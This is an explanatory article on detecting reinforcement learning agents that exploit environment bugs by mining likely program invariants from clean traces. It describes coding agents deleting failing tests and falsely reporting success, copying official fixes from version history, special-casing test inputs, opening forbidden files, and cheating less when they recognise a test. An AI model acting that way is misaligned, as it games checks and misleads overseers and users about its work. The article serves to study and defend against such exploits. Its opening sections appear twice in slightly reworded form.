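# Using mined program invariants to catch reinforcement learning agents that exploit environment bugs

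## Environment bugs, the agents that exploit them, and the idea of a mined invariant

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts inside a second program, the environment. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. The environment includes both the simulated world and the code that computes the reward. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, such as a lost game or a time limit. In Atari video games, which researchers have long used for testing, the agent receives the screen's pixels and the reward, and its actions are joystick movements.

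If triggering a mistake in that code earns more reward than doing the task, training will strengthen the behaviour that triggers it. An exploit is behaviour that gains reward through such a mistake. It is one kind of reward hacking, the wider class of behaviour that scores well while defeating the purpose of the task. Software engineers have tools that monitor a running program and infer rules that always seem to hold. An environment is also a program, so a broken rule might be a sign that an agent has found a bug.

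### A bug in the code and a badly chosen reward

In the arcade game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and finishes a level by changing the colour of all of them. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play it with an evolution strategy. This algorithm adds random noise to a network's parameters to make several hundred variants, plays one episode with each, and moves the parameters towards a weighted average of the best. It is an alternative to the usual reinforcement learning algorithms, but uses the same environments and scores. One resulting agent completed the first level and then jumped about, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million points before time ran out.

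The trick was also unreliable. Under different starting conditions, the same network scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation games. The best of the three Q\*bert training runs averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, about what eight games near a million points and 22 low-scoring ones would produce.

Another Q\*bert agent from the same experiments stood next to an enemy and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, and the points for killing it earned back the lost life, so the agent kept repeating the jump. This looks just as silly on video, but the program doesn't appear to have malfunctioned.

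Agents also exploit defects in physics simulators. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of walls, ramps and movable boxes. Hiders got a reward of 1 at each step while all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers got the opposite. After about 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to climb on top of a box, grab it and "surf" it over to the hiders' shelter, which was possible because the movement action applied a force to the agent whether or not it was standing on the ground. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that in the same experiment hiders exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI wrote in its post on the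 work that agents "quite often" find an unintended way to exploit the environment or the physics engine.

The problem in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, was different. The game rewards hitting targets along the course but not progress around it. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that circled in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire and hit other boats, but scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the race. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes this to a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps meant to make learning easier, that changed which strategy was best. Shaping avoids this problem when it is "potential-based", meaning roughly that each position has a fixed value and the agent receives the value of the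 position it reaches minus the value of the one it left. Circling back to the same position would then earn nothing overall, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave a new reward on every lap.

A practical way to tell the two failures apart is to ask what a repair would change. In Q\*bert it would change the faulty game logic, and in box surfing the rule about forces. In CoastRunners it would change the scoring, because the game ran as its programmers wrote it. Hide-and-seek also had one failure of the CoastRunners type, in which hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it forever. A 10-point penalty for leaving the play area repairs this by changing the reward. Box surfing is a less clear-cut bug than the one in Q\*bert because the code did what someone had typed, but nobody meant agents to push themselves through the air.

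### Coding agents, and how often they cheat

For a language model that writes software, the environment is typically a copy of a real project with a known fault, and the reward code runs the project's tests on the agent's finished code. An agent can easily make the tests appear to pass by deleting the ones that fail. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to convert a set of integration tests. When it could not convert one of them, it deleted that test and reported the job as done with a green tick. This happened in ordinary use, where there was no training reward to gain. Zhang's automated judge found severe overselling of this sort in 1.8% of 4,788 public coding sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce.

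In two reports from actual training, the tests worked correctly, and the defect was that the builders had left answers where agents could find them. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained agents on a mixture of tasks, reports that models took the official fix from a project's version history and copied a missing function from a leftover build directory. Its developers deleted the history and the leftover files, and also blocked agents from editing the test files. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also reports agents obtaining published fixes. Its developers then had a dedicated "hack agent" attack every environment, closed the leaks it found, and repeated this until it found no more. Because a copied fix does pass the tests, the only unusual event in such a run is the command that fetched it.

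Tests can also be too weak to tell a right fix from a wrong one. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined this problem in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults. Claude Sonnet 4, searching for loopholes, found patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct patch in 22.4% of the tasks. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 57.8%. Weak tests are like the CoastRunners case rather than the Q\*bert bug, because the test code runs as written but rewards too much.

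## Environment bugs, the agents that exploit them, and the idea of a mined invariant

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts inside a second program, the environment. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. The environment includes both the simulated world and the code that computes the reward. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end such as a lost game or a time limit. In the Atari video games that researchers have long used as a test bed, the agent receives the pixels on the screen and the reward, and its actions are joystick movements.

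If triggering a mistake in that code earns more reward than doing the task, training will strengthen whatever behaviour triggers it. An exploit is behaviour that gains reward through such a mistake. Exploits are one kind of reward hacking, the wider class of behaviour that scores well while defeating the purpose of the task. Software engineers have tools that monitor a running program and infer rules that seem always to hold. An environment is also a program, so a broken rule might mean that an agent has found a bug.

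### A bug in the code and a badly chosen reward

In the arcade game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and finishes a level by changing the colour of all of them. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained networks to play it with an evolution strategy, which adds random noise to a network's parameters to make several hundred variants, plays one episode with each, and moves the parameters towards a weighted average of the best. Evolution strategies are an alternative to the usual reinforcement learning algorithms, but they use the same environments and scores. One resulting agent completed the first level and then jumped about, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not advance to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million points before time ran out.

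The trick was also unreliable. Under different starting conditions, the same network scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation games. The best of the three Q\*bert training runs averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, which is roughly consistent with eight games near a million points and 22 low-scoring ones.

Another Q\*bert agent from the same experiments stood next to an enemy and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, and the points for killing it earned back the lost life, so the agent kept repeating the move. This loop defeats the purpose of the game just as thoroughly, but the program does not appear to have malfunctioned.

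Physics simulators have their own defects. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of walls, ramps and movable boxes. Once play began, hiders got a reward of 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers got the opposite. After about 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to climb on top of a box, grab it and "surf" it over to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the movement action applied a force to the agent whether or not it was standing on the ground. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that hiders in the same experiment also abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and that seekers launched themselves by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI wrote in its post on the work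 that agents "quite often" find an unintended way to exploit the environment or the physics engine.

CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, has a different flaw. It rewards hitting targets along the course but not progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Google DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps meant to make learning easier, that changed which strategy was best. Shaping doesn't change the best strategy when it is "potential-based", meaning roughly that each position has a fixed value and the agent gets the value of the position it reaches minus the value of the one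 it left. A full circle would then earn nothing, whereas the targets in CoastRunners gave new points on every lap.

A practical way to tell the two failures apart is to ask what a repair would change. Repairing Q\*bert would change the faulty game logic, and repairing box surfing would change the rule about forces. Repairing CoastRunners would change the scoring, because the game itself ran as its programmers wrote it. Hide-and-seek also had a failure like the one in CoastRunners. Hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly, and the remedy was to change the reward by adding a penalty for leaving the play area. Box surfing is closer to the border between the two failures than the Q\*bert bug is, because the code did what someone had typed, although nobody meant agents to push themselves along in mid-air.

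### Coding agents, and how often they cheat

For a language model that writes software, the environment is typically a copy of a real project with a known fault, and the reward code runs the project's tests on the agent's final version. An agent can easily make the tests appear to pass by deleting the ones that fail. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent asked to update a set of integration tests. When it could not convert one of them, it deleted that test and reported the tests as converted, with a green tick. This happened in ordinary use, with no training reward at stake. Zhang's automated judge found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of 4,788 public coding sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce.

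Cases from actual training are a little different, because the tests worked but the builders had left the answers within the agents' reach. *Maco-RL* (2026), which trained agents on a mixture of tasks, reports that models pulled the official fix out of a project's version history and copied missing code from a leftover build directory. The developers deleted the history and the leftovers, and protected the test files so that agents could not alter them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports agents obtaining published fixes in the same way. Its developers had a "hack agent" attack every environment, closed the leaks it found, and repeated this until it found no more. A copied fix passes the tests, so the sign of this exploit is the command that fetched the answer.

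Tests can also be too weak to tell a right fix from a wrong one. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults. When Claude Sonnet 4 searched for a loophole, 22.4% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaves differently from the correct one. The share was 57.8% when Claude Sonnet 5.5 searched, so the number of defective environments found depends heavily on which model is used. Weak tests belong in the same category as CoastRunners, though, because the test code runs as written and rewards too much.

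The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026, is the broadest recent comparison of how often models cheat. Its reward-hacking figure, reported for 20 models, is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the same test.

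| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Figure from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Faisal |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Faisal |

The intervals around these numbers are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), and the test defines reward hacking broadly enough to include bad behaviour that doesn't exploit a bug. In one scenario, for example, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a file another team was still using. The rate of bug exploits must therefore be some unknown fraction of the rates in the table.

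Low cheating rates may also partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it and saw cheating in 34% of runs. Telling the model in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiments took a few days, and peralice calls them tentative.

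How often agents cheat also depends a good deal on circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's submission. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that in July the UK AI Security Institute caught all five of the models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Cheating is rare in some models under some conditions, but it is far from eliminated.

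Unusually high scores reveal only some exploits, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows. The evaluators first read the anomalously high-scoring runs of OpenAI's o3 model. Where they found cheating, they read every run on the same tasks and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores. Many other tasks were scored only as pass or fail, so a pass obtained by cheating looked the same as a legitimate one. A detector that monitors what happens inside the environment would not depend on the score.

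### What an invariant is

Take the program inside a drinks machine. Suppose a recorder notes, every time the function that completes a sale finishes, the price, the money inserted, the change returned, and the number of cans before and after. The record is a trace, and the place in the code where the recorder takes its notes is a program point. After a thousand sales of single cans, a tool that searches the trace for regularities might report:

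- change = money inserted − price
- cans after = cans before − 1
- 80 ≤ price ≤ 250 (in pence)

An invariant is a property that always holds at a given point in a program. The tool has data from only a thousand sales, so it reports likely invariants, which are properties that held in every recorded run and that we guess will continue to hold. The two equations follow from what it means to sell a can. The price limits only reflect what the machine happens to stock, and they will fail when the owner adds an energy drink at three pounds, even though nothing is wrong.

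*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) lists the forms of invariant that the widely used Daikon tool looks for, including constants, ranges, linear relations, orderings and sortedness. *Debugging Memory Issues In Embedded Linux* (2012) describes the tool's two stages: a front end records the values of variables while the program runs, and a detector then examines the recording. This work is part of specification mining, which covers inferring any rule of correct behaviour from code or traces, including rules about the order of events, such as "the machine never drops a can before it has taken the money".

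Suppose a customer discovers that pressing the refund button just as the can drops returns all the coins. The change then equals the money inserted, so the first equation fails, and a monitor checking it would detect the exploit on the first free drink. A second customer discovers that the owner has priced every can at 10 pence by mistake, and buys them all. Both equations hold for every can. Checking the price limits would reveal the problem only if the owner made the mistake after the recording, because otherwise the tool would have learned 10 pence as a normal price.

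Recordings of honest Q\*bert play might yield the rule that the level number rises by one when the last platform changes colour, and the bug that makes the platforms blink would break that rule. This is a guess, since nobody in the study knew the cause of the bug, and the relation that failed may involve a variable no one would think to record. In CoastRunners, each target gives its proper points and reappears on schedule whether the boat is circling or racing honestly. The flawed scoring is present in every clean recording, so circling doesn't violate any rule mined from how targets score and reappear. A limit on targets hit per episode, taken from human games, might flag the circling boat, but it might also flag an honest agent that races better than people do, which is what the developers were hoping for.

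A rule such as "a box does not move while the agent holding it stands on top" could in principle catch box surfing, but checking it requires a record of what each agent is standing on. Baker and colleagues did track how far boxes moved during play, but that distance rose only slightly when surfing appeared.

### The proposal, and its nearest relatives

To build the proposed detector, developers record the environment while trusted players use it without exploiting bugs. These players might be people, simple scripts, or earlier agents whose runs someone has checked. A tool then infers likely invariants from these clean traces. During training, a monitor checks the invariants at the same program points and flags every episode that violates one, so that a person or an automatic rule can decide what to do. Nobody needs to know the bug in advance or write the invariants by hand, and in principle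 one tool could serve an arcade game, a physics simulator and a software repository.

Literature searches in early December 2026 found no published system that does exactly this. The closest is *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026), which uses equations that a correct simulator must satisfy. For a pendulum of length *L* with its bob at (*x*, *y*), *x*² + *y*² − *L*² must be zero. For Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing itself upright, the stored cosine and sine of each joint angle must satisfy *c*² + *s*² = 1. These equations hold whatever the agent does. Conservation of energy holds only while no motor is driving the system, so that rule needs a precondition stating when it applies. The paper lists six classes of environment and runs experiments on two. It looks for faults in the simulator but does not take the further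 step of catching agents that exploit them. The listed equations also come from physics, and a software repository has no physical laws from which to derive them.

*BenchShield* (2026) adds monitoring to the system that evaluates language-model agents. A formal model of that system guides the monitoring, whereas the proposal would use rules inferred from clean play. Of the 456 agent runs it analyses, 314 contained reward hacking, though that share describes this collection of runs and not any particular model. The order of events is more useful here. Exploits mostly emerged in the middle of a run and almost never began at the reward code. Typically, the agent first gained control of some state that the evaluator trusted, and the reward came out wrong only afterwards.

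## What must be recorded from an environment

A mined invariant can only relate values that appear in the trace. If the Q\*bert trace omits the level number, no tool can infer that the number should rise when the last platform changes colour, however much exploit-free play the developers collect. Developers have to choose what to record before they know which bug an agent will find.

The easiest place to record is the boundary between the agent and the environment. In Gymnasium, the standard Python library for reinforcement learning environments, every environment has a `step` function that takes an action and returns an observation, a reward, two flags that mark the end of an episode, and a dictionary where developers can put extra information. A few lines of code wrapped around `step` will record all of this for any Gymnasium environment, without anyone having to read its source.

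Many bugs barely show in the observations and rewards. An Atari observation is an image of 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers, and a template such as "x is at most c" is of little use for a single pixel. A tool could learn the largest reward Q\*bert gives for one step, but the million points from the bug may have been given as many rewards of ordinary size. Box surfing didn't produce rewards of an unusual size either.

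The table compares this boundary with four deeper levels. Its last two columns are judgements from what each exploit changes, not test results.

| Level | A record holds | Likely to leave a mark | Likely to leave none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `step` interface | Observation, action, reward | A single reward larger than any in honest play | Box surfing |
| Console memory | Every byte, without names | A score that climbs while the level is stuck | Q\*bert's enemy-killing loop, which breaks no game rule |
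| Physics simulator | Positions, velocities, forces, contacts | A launch that adds energy no motor supplied | Running away with a box forever |
| Python program | Arguments, return values, object fields | A drinks machine refund after the can has dropped | A fault confined to a local variable |
| Coding sandbox | Commands, exit codes, file changes, network requests | Edited tests, a downloaded fix | Code that recognises the test inputs |

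### Game memory and physics state

An emulator imitates a console in software, so the console's entire memory is available to record. The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, and the Arcade Learning Environment, the usual research software for these games, can return all of them after every frame. The same recorder works for every game on the console. A training run of 200 million frames, a common length, would take up only 25.6 GB before compression.

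The bytes have no names, though, so the trace may show that byte 57 went from 3 to 4, but somebody has to work out that byte 57 is the level. Many games also store the score as decimal digits, two to a byte, so that scores of 25, 50 and 75 are stored as the byte values 37, 80 and 117. An action that always adds 25 points then appears to add 43 and then 37, and a tool looking for "score after = score before + 25" will find nothing until someone decodes the byte.

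Physics simulators are easier to interpret because their variables have known meanings. MuJoCo, a widely used simulator that also ran the hide-and-seek environment, keeps arrays of positions and velocities and a list of contacts between bodies. It can also compute kinetic and potential energy if the user enables this. Detecting box surfing would require recording both the force on the agent and the agent's contacts.

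Simulators often take several short time steps for each action, so a recorder that reads the state once per action can miss a violent collision that begins and ends between readings.

### Function calls and object state in Python

The natural trace for an environment written in Python records values at the entry and exit of each function, as the drinks machine's trace does. According to Ernst and colleagues, Daikon uses parameters, return values, global variables and object fields, and adds 25 kinds of derived expression, such as the array element at a given index. In 2007 it had its own recorders for C, C++, Java and Perl. It also accepts plain tables, so a Python environment that writes one row per step could use it without a new recorder.

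Recording everything is very slow. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that Python's built-in tracing function slowed programs by 200 to 550 times, while hooks on selected functions typically slowed them by less than 2%. The programs they tested train neural networks and spend most of their time on the graphics processor. The same hook would slow a game step that takes a few microseconds by a much larger percentage.

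Another option is to build the recorder into the Python interpreter. *Anota* (2025), a tool for finding security flaws, does this and slows the standard Python benchmarks by 10% on average in its fullest tracing mode. *Anota* cites an overhead of 1.2 to 16 times for DynaPyt, which works from outside the interpreter. The slowdown varies widely between programs. *Anota*'s monitor for system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, added about 35% to the running time of benchmarks that constantly manage processes or threads, and 118% to that of one that writes formatted log messages.

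### Files, processes and test results in a coding sandbox

For a coding agent, the important events happen in the operating system. In *Signed RL Environments*, Ghosh (2026) records each command's arguments, exit code and output, and a hash of every file in the workspace after the command runs. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the file does. A gateway logs every network request, and a sensor logs each time the agent opens a file the task prohibits.

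In one of Ghosh's tasks, the agent must replace a leaked key in a simulated cloud without opening other services' secrets. Three Claude models made a total of 24 attempts, and in 11 of them the agent opened a forbidden file while searching the whole repository for the leaked key. A grader that checked only the final state would have missed this. When an extra paragraph in the instructions restated the rule at that step, the count fell to 0 of 24. This evidence comes from a reinforcement learning environment, but Ghosh wrote the rule by hand, and the models were being tested, not trained.

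Ghosh's rules check effects, such as an opened file or a request that contains a secret. They never match the text of a command, because an agent can write the same command in many ways. Mined invariants should probably check effects too, or they will break whenever a new agent phrases a command differently.

Recording effects is not always enough. Suppose an agent copies the official fix from a project's version history. Git, the usual program for storing that history, tends to pack many versions of a project into one large file, so innocently viewing last month's changes opens the same file as viewing the future fix. Only the command's arguments or output distinguish the two. A fix downloaded from GitHub, as in one of the cases in *MiMo-V2.6*, is easier to spot because it produces a network request.

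*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists three other known tricks: changing or deleting tests, exiting early with a success status, and writing code that treats the test inputs as special cases. Changing a test alters its hash. An early exit produces a success code without the usual summary of passed tests. Special-casing leaves no such mark, because the agent edits a file it is supposed to edit and the tests really pass, so the evidence is in what the code means. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), which covers 54 subcategories of coding exploit, found that language models, too, struggle significantly more with exploits that depend on the code's meaning than with ones that show in its form.

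Developers can also design an environment so that an exploit leaves a record. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants a hidden file containing the answer and flags any agent that reads it. This requires no inference, but it misses exploits that don't involve the file.

Logs kept by the agent's own software can miss a script that finishes within milliseconds, or a process that detaches from the command that started it and keeps running. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) records from inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, whenever a process starts or ends, or reads, writes or renames a file. In one test, it reconstructed a chain of events linking two processes through a file, which the ordinary log had missed. It slowed the tested workloads by only 0.2% to 3.5%. Ghosh instead closes the gap by ending all the agent's processes after every command.

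An agent with a command line might be able to edit the trace, unlike one with only a joystick. Ghosh therefore keeps the program that signs the records, and its key, on a network the agent cannot reach. Any edit made after signing makes the record fail verification.

### What automatic recording misses

Recording can be largely automatic for each platform. One recorder can serve all Atari games, another all MuJoCo simulations and another all Linux sandboxes. For Python, a generic recorder can list the fields of the environment object and save every number it finds. People still have to decode and name the values, and notice when the recorder misses important state.

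A trace can miss the values of local variables. Jiang and colleagues point out that Python calls no hook when a program assigns an ordinary variable. If a function computes a bonus wrongly in a local variable and then adds it to the score, the trace contains only the score before and after.

Recording from compiled code is even harder. Daikon's recorders for C and C++ must check that each pointer leads to valid memory before they follow it. *Assessing the Feasibility of Selective Instrumentation for Runtime Code Coverage* (2026) reports that in big-budget games, overhead makes it difficult to record even which parts of the code ran. Recording the values of variables would add more overhead.

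Some newer environments use JAX, a library that compiles numerical Python code. JAX runs a compiled function's Python code only during compilation, so a hook inside it won't fire during play. However, the `step` function in these environments usually takes the entire state as an argument and returns the updated state. Saving that result gives a more complete trace than hooks would.

Training also runs hundreds or thousands of copies of an environment at once. Each record needs a copy number and an episode number, or the tool may compare the cans in one drinks machine with the cans in another. Copies often restart automatically when an episode ends, so a rule such as "the score never falls" will break at every restart unless the trace marks the boundary between episodes.

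If full recording is too slow, developers can fully record only a few copies of the environment. If an exploit occurs in 1% of episodes, 300 fully recorded episodes have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of capturing it at least once. That is enough to discover a bug, but the monitor would miss most of the episodes that use it, and the agent would still collect those rewards.

### Runtime monitoring of video games

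Researchers at the Université du Québec à Chicoutimi have tried a similar kind of monitoring on video games. They were looking for ordinary bugs, and they wrote the rules by hand. Varvaressos, Vaillancourt and colleagues (2013), in *Runtime Monitoring of Temporal Logic Properties in a Platform Game*, began with Infinite Mario Bros, an open-source remake of a Nintendo game. They added instructions at about 30 places in its code to report events such as a jump or an enemy's death. They wrote the rules in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. One rule was:

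G (name = EnemyFireballDeath → X name = FireballDisappear)

G means "always" and X means "at the next event". When a fireball kills an enemy, the next event must be the fireball disappearing, so that it cannot hit anything else. The game produced about 2.9 events per second, and checking ten rules could take 9 milliseconds per event, with no noticeable effect on play.

*Etude de faisabilité du runtime monitoring dans les jeux vidéo* (Varvaressos, 2014), a master's thesis, extended this to four games. For the last two, Varvaressos recorded from the game loop, the code that repeatedly updates everything in the game. This required one insertion instead of an estimated 100 or more.

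| Game | Lines of code | Where the bugs came from | Overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infinite Mario Bros | 6,000 | Inserted by hand | 1.5% |
| Pyramid Rising 2 | Unknown | Real ones, already fixed, put back by hand | 5% |
| Pingus | 40,000 | Inserted by hand | 6.7% |
| Bos Wars | 113,000 | Real ones from the public bug list | 7% |

The first two overheads include checking the rules. The last two cover only the recording, because the monitor ran as a separate program.

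In Pingus, a puzzle game about guiding penguins, each snapshot gave every penguin's position, speed and current action. One rule required that a penguin falling faster than the fatal speed still be falling, or have drowned or been squashed, in the next snapshot. Totals can also be useful. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) describes queries on the same game that count the penguins with a given skill, and a rule that no penguin vanishes would need a similar count.

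Varvaressos also borrows a distinction between bugs that are visible in a single snapshot, such as a character jumping too high, and bugs that are visible only when compared with earlier snapshots, such as a character stuck in mid-air at a normal height. Detecting the second kind requires keeping some history.

Gymnasium's `step` function corresponds to the game loop, so the snapshot method should carry over easily to training environments, but the overhead figures will not apply. A Pingus snapshot took 0.4 milliseconds on an old 2 GHz processor, in a game that updated 167 times per second. An environment that runs 5,000 steps per second spends only 0.2 milliseconds on each, so a 0.4-millisecond snapshot at every step would triple its running time. Newer computers and a more compact format than the thesis's XML text would reduce the overhead, but training runs as fast as it can rather than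 at a human player's pace, so snapshots would still slow it down.

*Automated Bug Finding in Video Games*, a later paper by the same group (Varvaressos, Lavoie and colleagues, 2014), covered five games, and its 2017 journal version covered six, again including real bugs. The researchers often knew which bug they wanted to catch, which made choosing the rules easier than it would be for an unknown exploit. Still, some of their rules look easy to mine. For instance, Pyramid Rising 2 allows one elephant upgrade per level, and every recording of honest play would follow that rule.

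### Where clean traces come from

Random play takes almost no effort to record and seldom exploits bugs, but it covers little of the environment. A random agent will rarely finish the first level of Q\*bert, so the trace will contain few examples of the level change where the bug appeared.

Scripts can reach those places reliably. Each of Ghosh's tasks comes with two honest solutions, which must earn full reward before the task is released and could also be recorded as clean traces. Two recordings are far too few, though, because anything they happen to share will look like a rule. Ernst and colleagues give an example from a program that manages a stack of objects. Daikon reported that no element of the stack was ever null. The program allowed null elements, but the tests had never put one on the stack.

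Human players are more varied, but they are slow and expensive, and those who know a glitch may well use it. Earlier versions of the agent can produce as much play as needed, in roughly the situations that later versions will meet, but they are also the most likely to have already found an exploit. Agents saved before box surfing appeared would give traces free of it, but they probably spent little time on top of boxes, so a tool would have had few examples of how boxes behave when someone stands on them.

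Contamination is a serious problem because the basic inference method, as Ernst and colleagues describe it, starts with every possible invariant and discards any that a single sample contradicts. If one customer among the thousand recorded at the drinks machine used the refund trick, the rule "change = money inserted − price" is discarded, and the monitor will never flag the trick. A tool that looks for preconditions might do something worse and infer that the equation holds except when someone presses refund.

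The more recordings developers make, the more likely it is that at least one contains the exploit. If a fraction *p* of recordings contain it, the chance that *n* independent recordings are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, this is 37% for 1,000 recordings and 0.7% for 5,000. In Ghosh's key-replacement task, the rate was 11 in 24, so five recordings would all be clean only about 5% of the time. But developers need many recordings to get rid of coincidences like the one about null elements.

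Developers can reduce the risk by attacking the environment first, as *MiMo-V2.6* did with its hack agent, and fixing the holes they find before recording. They can also mine each source separately and compare the results. A rule that holds in the scripts' traces but not in those of earlier agents is either too narrow or a sign that an agent has already found a bug, and developers can start looking at the record that contradicts the rule.

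## How likely invariants are inferred from traces

In a hypothetical game, an agent walks around a grid with five coins, each worth one point, and an episode ends when the agent leaves through a door. Developers record 200 clean episodes. After every step, they log how many coins the agent holds, how many are still on the map, and the score. When an episode ends, they log how many steps it took. The inference tool receives these numbers with no explanation of what they represent.

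Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, describe how Daikon turns such columns into rules. It works in four stages at each program point:

1. Apply every template to every variable, pair of variables and triple of variables. Each result is a candidate rule.
2. Go through the samples one at a time, and discard a candidate as soon as a sample contradicts it. A sample is the set of values from one visit to the program point.
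3. For each survivor, calculate how likely random numbers would be to obey it too. Drop it if that is too likely.
4. Drop survivors that follow from other survivors.

### Candidates and samples

The 2001 article lists a few dozen templates. The table gives some of them, with rules they could produce in the coin game.

| Applied to | Some of the templates | A rule in the coin game |
| --- | --- | --- |
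| One number | Constant, small set of values, range, never 0, fixed remainder on division | 0 ≤ score ≤ 5 |
| Two numbers | *y* = *ax* + *b*, ordering, any one-number rule about *x* + *y* or *x* − *y* | held + on map = 5 |
| Three numbers | *z* = *ax* + *by* + *c*, functions such as the larger of two numbers | score after = score before + coins picked up |
| A list | Sorted, every element within a range | every coin's column is between 0 and 9 |
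| A list and a number | The number is in the list | the coin just picked up was on the map |

By 2007 Daikon had 75 forms of invariant, as Ernst and colleagues report, and users can add their own.

Suppose the first episode includes these samples:

| Step | Held | On map | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 15 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 22 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

At step 6, the candidates "held = 0" and "held < on map" both fit. The agent picks up a coin at step 7, which rules out "held = 0". "Held < on map" holds until the agent picks up the third coin, at step 22. For the template "on map = *a* × held + *b*", the tool needs only the samples from steps 6 and 7 to find *a* = −1 and *b* = 5. It then only has to check each new sample against "on map = 5 − held", which holds throughout all 200 episodes.

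An inferred invariant can also hold only by accident in the traces, as the rule about null stack elements did. For example, "the score rises by 0 or 1 per step" is true only as long as every coin is worth one point, and it will become false if a designer adds a gold coin worth five.

The templates also limit what the tool can find. If levels have different numbers of coins, the total is no longer always 5, but it still shouldn't change during an episode. Expressing this invariant takes four variables (coins held and coins on the map, before and after the step), and Ernst and colleagues deliberately left out linear relations among four variables to limit computation. A developer can work around this by recording the total as a separate variable, but has to think of the total first.

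If the game had a shop, the coin total would fall whenever the agent bought something, so that rule would need a precondition. Daikon can report rules of the form "if A, then B", where A comes from a built-in list, a file the user supplies, or helper tools that analyse the code or group similar samples. (The tool that Jiang and colleagues built for neural network training infers such preconditions by its own method.)

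### Ruling out coincidence

A rule that survives only a few samples may be a coincidence. Take the rule "*x* is never 0". If *x* can take *r* values, all equally likely, one sample avoids 0 with probability 1 − 1/*r*, and *s* independent samples all avoid it with probability

(1 − 1/*r*)ˢ

Daikon reports the rule only if this probability is below a limit, which the 2001 article sets at 0.01. With ten possible values, the probability is 0.0108 after 43 samples and 0.0097 after 44, so Daikon needs 44 samples to report the rule. For a byte of Atari memory, which has 256 possible values, it needs 1,177.

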